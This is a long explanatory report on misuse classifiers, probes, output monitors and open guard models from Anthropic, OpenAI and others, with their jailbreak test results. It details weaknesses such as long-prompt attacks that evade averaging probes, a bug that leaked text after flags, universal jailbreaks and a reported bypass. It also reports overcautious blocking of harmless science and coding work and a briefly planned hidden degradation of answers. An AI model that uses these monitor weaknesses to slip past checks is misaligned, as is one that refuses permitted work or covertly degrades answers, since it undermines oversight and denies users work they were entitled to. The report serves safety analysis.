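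The same DeepMind researchers found that a simple probe can miss attacks in long texts. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where a few harmful lines hardly change the average. Their chosen probe, which has a more complex design and uses the highest average over any 10 neighboring tokens, missed only 3% of the long attacks. Anthropic's probe also averages over short stretches, so it should be less prone to this problem. But Anthropic cut the exchanges in its comparison to 20,000 tokens, while some of DeepMind's prompts had more than 900,000.

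DeepMind's work supports using probes in cascades. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the two made fewer errors than either did alone. The researchers also report that a combination costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash outperformed it. The margins of error were wide for both results.

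### Results of the combined system

Anthropic's final system runs a probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It decides those exchanges using a weighted combination of both scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average relative compute of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.433. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction, and a 40-fold reduction from the original exchange classifier. It puts the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

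The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the separate filters.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
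| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest failure rate, with one failure in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of attacks, and no participant found a universal jailbreak. But at the previous cascade's rate, that many attempts would produce only about 1.7 failures, so the lower rate is little evidence that the probe made the system more robust. The probe clearly let the system run on far less compute, with no obvious loss of protection.

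The case for reading whole exchanges looks stronger when the results for the three newer systems are pooled. They had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. If all four systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. Anthropic also gave participants more help in the last two tests, including sample questions and the grading criteria, which should have made those systems easier to break. The newer systems were probably more robust than the separate filters, but the last two also used newer classifiers, so these tests can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the prompt and answer together.

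Most of the drop in refusals came from improvements other than replacing the separate filters. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but by the time of the new tests, its version of the separate filters refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. That rate equals 500 refusals per million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with weapons, no more than 100 of those refusals could be correct, and at least four in five would be mistakes. Few users would be affected, though, because the system would refuse only about one in every 2,000 to 2,500 harmless exchanges.

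Anthropic also warns that software bugs can defeat a good classifier. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The output monitor had flagged the harmful text, but a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. Companies also have to train a new probe for each new model they release, because each probe reads the activations of a particular model.

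### When the prompt misleads the monitor

Showing a monitor the prompt could also make it worse. If a prompt looks alarming, the monitor might flag the answer whatever it contains, making the same mistakes as an input filter.

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) ran Llama Guard 3 on the same answers with and without the prompts, a comparison Anthropic never made with its own classifiers. They mainly wanted to find out how well guard models work in Southeast Asia. They assembled 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in English and seven regional languages, including Thai, Tamil and Burmese. Some were translations of English test questions, corrected by native speakers. Others concerned local customs and taboos. For one set of these, four annotators from the relevant country judged whether each prompt and answer was safe, sensitive or harmful.

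For the comparison, Llama Guard classified prompts and answers in two runs. When it classified the answers, one run included the prompt and the other hid it. Among safe answers to harmful prompts, the share where it flagged the prompt and also wrongly flagged the answer fell from 4% to 1% when the prompt was hidden. But among harmful answers to harmful prompts, the share where it flagged the prompt and passed the answer rose from 16% to 26%.

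The value of that trade depends on how often harmful prompts lead to harmful answers. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, about 7% did. At that rate, 1,000 harmful prompts would produce 70 harmful answers and 930 safe ones. If the monitor also saw the prompt, it would catch about 7 more of the harmful answers and wrongly flag about 28 more of the safe ones. A company might gladly accept four extra false flags for each extra catch when the subject is weapons, especially since Anthropic's exchange classifier is meant to block dangerous prompts anyway. The trade would look much worse for a category such as insults or mild violence.

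Tasawong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts encourage the guard model to rely on the prompt as a shortcut instead of carefully evaluating the answer. Their results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a guard model that properly uses the prompt to interpret ambiguous answers and sometimes makes errors.

They also report that Llama Guard misclassified over 99% of the pairs in which a safe prompt drew a harmful answer, the kind of case an output monitor is meant to catch. The result mostly shows that Llama Guard passes borderline material on which the annotators often disagreed, because the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. By their published counts, about 866 pairs fall into this group under that rule. In 830 of them, both the prompt and the answer were merely sensitive, and only 18 combined a clearly safe prompt with a clearly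 harmful answer.

Lenin and colleagues found better evidence of a shortcut. Their monitor usually gave the same verdict on a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. In a later version of the monitor, 37.4% of the false flags came within the first three tokens of the answer, too early for it to contain much. At the first token, the average harm score was 0.59 for the safe answers that the monitor eventually flagged and 0.24 for those it passed. Almost all of that difference must have come from the prompts.

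Better training examples reduced the monitor's reliance on the shortcut. Lenin and colleagues first relabeled about 19,000 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the monitor began to treat whole topics as safe. They then wrote 106,043 new answers, pairing each safe answer with a harmful one to the same prompt. The paired answers had similar wording and length, so only their content could reveal the label. They trained a copy of the monitor on these answers and averaged its weights with those of the original.

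On six public tests, false flags fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912, and recall rose from 69.8% to 80.5%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers decided what new examples to write by studying the original monitor's mistakes on the same tests. The averaging undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the retrained monitor detected 72.6% of the harm that began partway through an answer, while the averaged one detected only 47.6%. The researchers still released an averaged version because it had the better overall balance of precision and recall.

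## Claude Fable 5: what a product does when a filter fires

Most of the products described so far block the prompt or cut off the answer when a classifier raises a flag. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, a less capable model answers instead. This is called a fallback. Over the six months after the release, Anthropic revised the classifiers several times, mostly because they blocked too much, and once because someone had got past them.

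### The launch in June 2026

At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had made generally available, and warned that people could misuse its cybersecurity skills to do serious damage. Vetted organizations could get the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and users saw a notice about the switch.

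Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it worried that a well-funded group could now get help with dangerous research. In one test, the new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did better than specialized protein models without being trained for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. To release the model quickly, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and planned to narrow the classifier later.

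A false flag harms the user less if it leads to a slightly worse answer than if it leads to a refusal, so a company that uses fallbacks can tolerate more false flags. But a harmful request may still get an answer. That answer is limited to what the weaker model would have given anyway, which helps only if the weaker model is safe enough. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic now chooses the fallback model by subject. As of its September documentation, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still went to Opus 4.8.

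Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a typical session had ten exchanges and flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would mean about one exchange in 200, or ten times the Sonnet rate. Fallback rates also differed greatly between users. A biologist at launch would have seen fallbacks on almost every request, while a programmer might never see one.

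### Which text the classifiers read

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the cybersecurity safeguards use the same kind of cascade as the weapons classifiers, with a probe as the first stage. A probe can't run until the model starts to process the prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, therefore oversimplifies, at least for cybersecurity, when it describes the classifiers as screening each prompt before it reached Fable 5. Anthropic trained the new classifiers mostly on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

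The cybersecurity and biology classifiers look for harmful answers as well as harmful requests. Anthropic's description of the distillation classifier mentions only requests, so that one may work mainly as an input filter.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, not just the user's message, including files, web search results and its memory of past conversations. Text that someone else wrote, such as a page from a web search, can therefore trigger a fallback.

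One of Anthropic's tests suggests how much the classifiers depend on what the model does after the first prompt. In the test, a model has up to 300 turns to build working attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. The assignment was in the prompt from the beginning, so the model's work presumably triggered the later flags. A filter that read only the first prompt would have missed any attempt it didn't flag immediately.

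Anthropic kept this design in later versions. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity and the same safeguards for biology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, again with safeguards in both subjects.

### When the flag comes partway through an answer

The classifiers keep checking while Fable 5 writes, so they can flag an answer after the user has read part of it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes what happens to that part.

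| Developer's settings | Text written before the flag | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming, with fallback | Stays in the answer | The fallback model continues from it |
| No streaming, with fallback | The developer never receives it | The fallback model answers from the beginning |
| No fallback | The developer should discard it | The answer ends with a refusal and usually a reason |

With streaming and a fallback, a marker in the answer shows where Fable 5 stopped and a second model took over. The second model receives the text that Fable 5 had written but not its private reasoning. That text is harmless if the classifier reacted early, but if it reacted late, the user keeps whatever harmful text came before the flag, and a weaker model has it as a starting point. Turning off streaming avoids this, but the user then has to wait for the whole answer.

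By default, Anthropic's own apps rerun a blocked request on an Opus model and label the answer with that model's name. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. Developers have to turn on fallback to another model themselves.

A flag can affect more than one answer. After a fallback, the apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback because the classifiers can still read the original request. For developers who use fallbacks, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again, but one false flag can also leave a user with a weaker model for a long stretch of work. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*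 tells developers without a fallback to remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard, which worked differently and applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards.

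Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the system card's original wording. According to that wording, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective without users seeing the change, rather than hand the requests to another model. It could change the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations as it wrote, or retrain a small part of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

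Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes two critics of the policy. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling," and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile." According to Fortune, critics expect a tool either to do what the user asks or to tell the user that it won't.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days. By June 11 it had rewritten the system card so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an Opus model, as in cybersecurity and biology. It also apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

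Anthropic saw a trade-off between showing users when a filter fires and keeping the filter narrow. Someone who sees each flag can reword a request until the flags stop, and so learn where the filter's boundary lies. To allow for this, the company has to make a visible filter broader, which means it catches more harmless requests. A hidden filter gives an attacker much less to learn from, so it can be narrower.

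That argument is sound but incomplete, because it omits the harm done by a false flag that nobody can see. Suppose the hidden filter wrongly flagged an ordinary machine-learning question as frontier development. The user would get a poor answer, might trust it, and would have no reason to try another model. They also couldn't report the mistake, so Anthropic would lose one of its main sources of information about false positives. A visible fallback avoids these problems, even if it is triggered more often.

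Some evidence suggests that the visible filter did not have to become very broad. By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the subjects in which it measured few false positives. But such requests are rare, so a low number of mistakes doesn't necessarily mean a low rate.

### Harmless questions that the classifiers blocked

The broad classifiers made it hard for outsiders to test Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic uses these records to find attacks that span many requests and to identify false positives.

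On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The drop implies that the classifiers blocked about 40% of the questions. These are exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and answering them would not help anyone build a weapon.

Yet Anthropic had set the classifier to flag most of chemistry and biology, so many of those blocks were correct under the written rule. Whether they count as false positives depends on whether the standard is that rule or actual danger. A classifier can have excellent precision when measured against the rule and very poor precision when measured against danger.

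Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and calls this its safety margin. The margin catches some harmful requests that a tighter boundary would miss. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, since someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

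Researchers at Amazon found an early bypass that prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

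Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. When it tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By that account, the margin had worked as intended. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging, so many programmers got worse service because of a technique that, in Anthropic's view, had given attackers nothing new.

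After the return, Anthropic published more detail on what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defenses by breaking in | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
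| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

"Dual use" means that the same work can help attackers and defenders. Anthropic notes that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime mainly in who is doing it and with whose permission. An output monitor has no advantage over an input filter in telling them apart, because the answer contains the same technical steps whether the user is a tester or a criminal. Better classifiers can't solve this problem on their own, so Anthropic also runs programs that check who its users are and give approved ones fewer restrictions.

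### Redrawing the biology rules

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and support doctors and nurses in more of their clinical work.

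Anthropic made the change by rewriting the constitution, the written rules behind the classifier, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on examples based on the revised rules and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks gives an idea of how imprecise the original classifier was. If the new classifier still catches everything that the old one caught and the revised rules forbid, at most about 15% of the old flags were correct under the new rules. But the announcement gives no figure for recall, so some of the drop could come from dual-use requests that the new classifier misses.

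Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for most professional biology research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for this kind of work might come from a drug company or a poisoner, and sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

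Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity rules with Fable 5.1 in September. The new version is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The classifier can see which kind of code is in the exchange, so the rule uses that as a rough substitute for the user's identity, though it also blocks people with innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks.

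A change in billing suggests where false positives remained. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* said developers would not pay for a request refused before the model had written anything. By September, Anthropic charged for these refusals in biology, AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It wanted to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and it chose the subjects where it measured the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity refusals remained free, which suggests that Anthropic expected to block more harmless requests there. Some legitimate scientists would still pay for biology refusals, because blocking a virologist's work is correct under the rules and so doesn't count as a false positive.

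### Traffic that the classifiers never saw

Changing the rules or the threshold does not affect traffic that bypasses the classifier. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Most of that period came before Fable 5's launch, so the gap was not a fault in the new safeguards.

If the classifiers had blocked 0.05% of the exchanges, the same share as in ordinary Sonnet 4.5 traffic, they would have stopped about 66,000, most of them probably harmless. Contractors may use the models very differently from the public, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

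Tests of a classifier don't detect this kind of failure, because testers run them on systems where the classifier is on. If harm is equally common in screened and unscreened traffic,

overall recall = share of traffic screened × recall on screened traffic.

A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it screens, but screens only 80% of traffic, catches 76% overall. Microsoft's filters have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since they let requests through when the filtering service is down. A company can review unscreened exchanges for misuse afterwards, but by then the user already has the answers.

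### The pause in November 2026

On November 30, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, Anthropic had instead released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad, because waiting for better ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

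## OpenAI's two-stage monitors and open-weight guard models

At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier flagged most biology questions, harmless or not. OpenAI splits the same job between two models. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower model then reasons about whether the answer is dangerous. Developers without OpenAI's resources can download guard models that do similar work. Because anyone can run these open-weight guards, they also provide evidence on whether answers are harder to judge than prompts and whether a monitor needs to reason before it decides.

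### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI had already used this two-stage design for ChatGPT agent when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a topic classifier first checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor classifies the generator's answer using a written taxonomy of biological threats. The category determines whether the user may see the answer.

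| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | Help with work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use |
| High-risk dual use | Help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work |

The reasoning monitor has to separate the first two categories from all other biology, so a textbook explanation of how vaccines work should reach the user even though the topic classifier flagged it.

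The system checks the user's messages, the generator's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so it works as both an input filter and an output monitor. For products that developers build on GPT-5, OpenAI can also vary when it checks answers. If it has already flagged one of a developer's users, it may withhold that user's answers until the monitor has cleared them. In other cases, it may check an answer while the generator is writing it and interrupt it. OpenAI can tell a developer's users apart only if the developer sends an identifier for each of them. Microsoft's abuse monitoring has the same limit.

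### How the recall of the two stages multiplies

OpenAI tested the two models separately.

| Model | What it had to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk help, among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

An answer gets blocked only if both models flag it, so

overall recall = recall of the topic classifier × recall of the reasoning monitor on what it receives.

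If the generator writes 1,000 dangerous answers, the topic classifier passes 960 to the reasoning monitor and misses 40. The monitor catches 83.8% of the 960, or about 804, and misses the other 156. Overall recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, which is lower than the recall of either model alone.

By contrast, an input filter and an output monitor that can each block an exchange on their own catch more together than either would alone. With the same recalls and independent misses, they would let through only 4% × 16.2%, or about 0.6%, of the dangerous exchanges. OpenAI can't let the topic classifier block exchanges on its own, because it would block biology homework.

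The 80% figure is only a rough guide to how the system performs in use. The topic classifier's 96% recall is for all biology, and its recall on dangerous biology could be higher or lower. OpenAI also deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test hard by including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

Attackers from outside the company had less success than an 80% recall would suggest. Participants in a competition on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts to get weapons information from GPT-5 and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI examined 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading mistakes. But the 60 examples came from six groups of similar jailbreaks. A monitor with 80% recall would catch all six groups about a quarter of the time if it either caught or missed each group as a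 whole. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor, found a jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI began patching it.

A single miss matters less if an attacker needs many answers. OpenAI expects severe harm to take weeks or months of persistent questions. If the monitor has 80% recall and its misses are independent, the chance of getting five dangerous answers in a row past it is about 0.03%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a trick that gets past the monitor once will probably work again.

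### What changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two stages, which now cover cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. The topic stage combines text classifiers with probes, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. This should reduce the topic stage's misses. But by the 2025 figures, a perfect topic stage would raise overall recall only from 80% to 84%, so a better reasoning monitor could have raised it more. OpenAI reports that this monitor has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5," presumably meaning the monitor it used with that earlier model.

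OpenAI also uses probes to decide when to hold back an answer. If the generator's activations suggest it may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the stream while a separate check runs on the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Unlike Amazon's service, which holds back either every chunk or none, this system delays only answers that look suspicious. If the probe flags an answer by mistake, the user has a short wait.

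OpenAI first deployed these pauses with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and reserves them for higher-risk uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, which may be why Luna, the third and cheapest model, was not included at first.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. At these rates, if 1,000 in a million biology requests were harmful, the newer system would refuse about 167 more of the harmful requests and about 37,000 more of the harmless ones. The real increase in refusals of harmless requests is probably smaller, because test writers tend to choose harmless requests that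 look suspicious. The figures also include refusals by the generator itself, so they don't measure the monitor's effect alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, again with biology classifiers outside the generator. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to test each layer alone. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. Every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. Testing only the complete product would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked what the generator failed to refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

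### Blocked answers and account reviews

The real-time monitor controls whether an individual answer reaches the user. It blocks some dual-use help that the generator's training would allow, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments or chaining software exploits. OpenAI lets vetted researchers get some of this help, but not in the highest-risk categories.

Account review looks for patterns across conversations. In 2025, OpenAI combined automated scans with reviews by specialists in biological threats. It banned users who tried to create a biological threat, and it could notify the police in extreme cases. By September 2026, OpenAI had more options short of a ban, including monitoring an account more closely, blocking more of its requests and suggesting that the user apply for vetted access. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch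 on for accounts it considers risky, so a flag on one answer can change how the generator responds to later prompts.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring for harm that no user asked for. A separate monitor checks the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data. An input filter would be little use because the prompt may be innocent. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end the conversation, but the agent may take some harmful actions first. Some requests on one of OpenAI's developer interfaces contain nothing that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can still raise an alert about these requests, but it can't follow the whole task or pause the conversation automatically.

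### Guard models that anyone can download

Open-weight guard models differ in what they classify and when they classify it. Llama Guard treats classifying prompts and classifying answers as separate tasks. Its newer versions include Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also accepts images, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a developer's policy and a piece of text, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI describes its reasoning monitor as similar to this model. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas Anthropic had to retrain its biology classifier after rewriting the constitution. The drawback is that the reasoning adds a delay.

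Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that labels each token as it appears. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) explains that Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" for content that some policies allow and others forbid. A developer can decide how strict to be without retraining the guard.

Zaratiana and colleagues built GLiGuard, a guard model with only 0.3 billion parameters. Most guard models generate their verdict as text, one token at a time. GLiGuard instead receives a list of possible labels followed by the text to check, and scores all the labels at once. It can judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe, whether an answer is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm is present, and which of 11 jailbreak methods a prompt uses. It ran up to 17 times faster than the larger guards in the comparison.

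GLiGuard also interprets each token using the text on both sides of it. This helps it detect harm that only becomes clear late in an answer. But when an answer is streamed, GLiGuard has to process the whole text again each time new text arrives, because the new text changes the context of the earlier tokens. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computation.

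*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which checks a streamed answer at the end of each sentence. It takes the prompt, any image and the answer so far, and outputs a probability of harm without generating any text.

| Guard | What it reads | When it gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A prompt, or an answer with its prompt | After the text is complete |
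| gpt-oss-safeguard | The text and the developer's policy | After reasoning about the text |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | The exchange so far | At every token |
| GLiGuard | A prompt, an answer or both, with a list of labels | After one pass over the text |
| ResponseGuard | The prompt, any image and the answer so far | After every sentence |

### Scores on prompts and answers

Benchmarks for guard models usually report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

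F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

A guard model's size does not reliably predict its score. Across five sets of prompts, Zaratiana and colleagues measured an average F1 of 87.7 for GLiGuard, 82.5 for Llama Guard 4 and 69.6 for the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. PolyGuard scored highest on prompts, at 89.4. On four sets of answers, GLiGuard had the second-best average. GLiGuard may have had some advantage, because one of the prompt sets came from the same project as its training data.

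Na compared the 2-billion-parameter ResponseGuard with two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides. One version, Eco, is tuned to reason more briefly. The averages give more weight to larger test sets and include results on some images.

| Guard | Average F1 on prompts | Average F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard | 75.91 | 77.31 |
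| GuardReasoner-VL, two versions | 77.39 to 78.71 | 76.56 to 77.14 |

ResponseGuard scored higher on answers than on prompts, while the reasoning guards scored higher on prompts. Neither result shows which task is harder, because the prompts and answers came from different test sets. The choice of test set affects scores far more than the task does. On answers alone, ResponseGuard's F1 ranged from 69.6 on one set of text exchanges to 91.9 on another.

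F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 90 if half the items are harmful. If only a tenth are harmful, the same guard's precision falls to 50% and its F1 to 64.

Hu and colleagues' study makes a fairer comparison because it uses prompts and answers from the same exchanges, with the same definitions of harm. In that study, GPT-5 missed a far larger share of the harmful answers than of the harmful prompts. This is better evidence that answers are harder to judge, at least for GPT-5 on those exchanges.

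### Whether a guard needs to reason

Reasoning takes time, and an output monitor may have to give many verdicts during one answer. If an answer has 20 sentences and a guard writes about 100 tokens of reasoning per verdict, checking after every sentence would take 2,000 tokens, possibly more than the answer itself. An input filter needs to reason only once per prompt. ResponseGuard writes no reasoning, and Na measured it as about 150 times faster than the standard reasoning guard.

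ResponseGuard lost no accuracy on average. It scored 77.31 on answers, compared with 76.56 for the standard reasoning guard and 77.14 for Eco, but these leads are tiny. Another 2-billion-parameter guard that Na trained without reasoning scored 76.69, so changing the underlying model made almost as much difference as adding or removing the reasoning.

The leads also depend on how the test sets are weighted. ResponseGuard did best on the two largest sets of text answers, Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, while the reasoning guards did best on the three smaller ones. If all five counted equally, ResponseGuard and the standard reasoning guard would tie at 81.3, and Eco would lead slightly at 81.6. These results suggest that the guards are about equally accurate on answers, which still favors the one that is 150 times faster.

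Na also had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Na takes this as a sign that the guard's verdict is largely fixed before it writes the reasoning to justify it. But a guard that reasoned well would also reach the same verdict each time. Na's earlier study of text moderation is more convincing because it removed the reasoning from the same underlying model and found that accuracy did not change.

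The reasoning guards still scored higher overall on prompts. Na suggests that reasoning may help a guard infer what a user intends, whereas the harm in an answer is usually explicit. That would be a difference between moderating prompts and moderating answers, but the evidence for it is thin. On text prompts, ResponseGuard scored within about a point of the reasoning guard, and most of the overall gap came from two sets of images. On one set of harmful images, the reasoning guard scored 70.93 and ResponseGuard 65.52. Na found that the reasoning guard gave little attention to the images when deciding, and suspects that limits in both guards' image processing explain the gap. But a weakness that both guards share can't explain why one scored higher, though a difference between their underlying models might.

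OpenAI's reasoning monitor has a harder task than recognizing an insult or a threat. It must estimate how much a biology answer would help someone with a dangerous project, then apply a detailed taxonomy. Na's general safety benchmarks may not test this task, so the evidence above doesn't show that the monitor is wasteful. OpenAI also limits the computation by running the monitor only on content that an earlier classifier has flagged.

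### Specialized guards and general-purpose models

In BELLS, a 2025 benchmark of moderation tools, general-purpose language models that were simply asked whether a user's question was harmful did better than specialized filters. If that held everywhere, a company might do best to moderate with the strongest general model it could afford.

Later tests only partly support this. Na tested Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 56.5 on answers. A guard model one-sixth its size scored 74.8. But the general-purpose model narrowly beat Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model with 11 billion parameters, which scored 54.0. On the set of harmful images, Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 was 0.48 out of 100.

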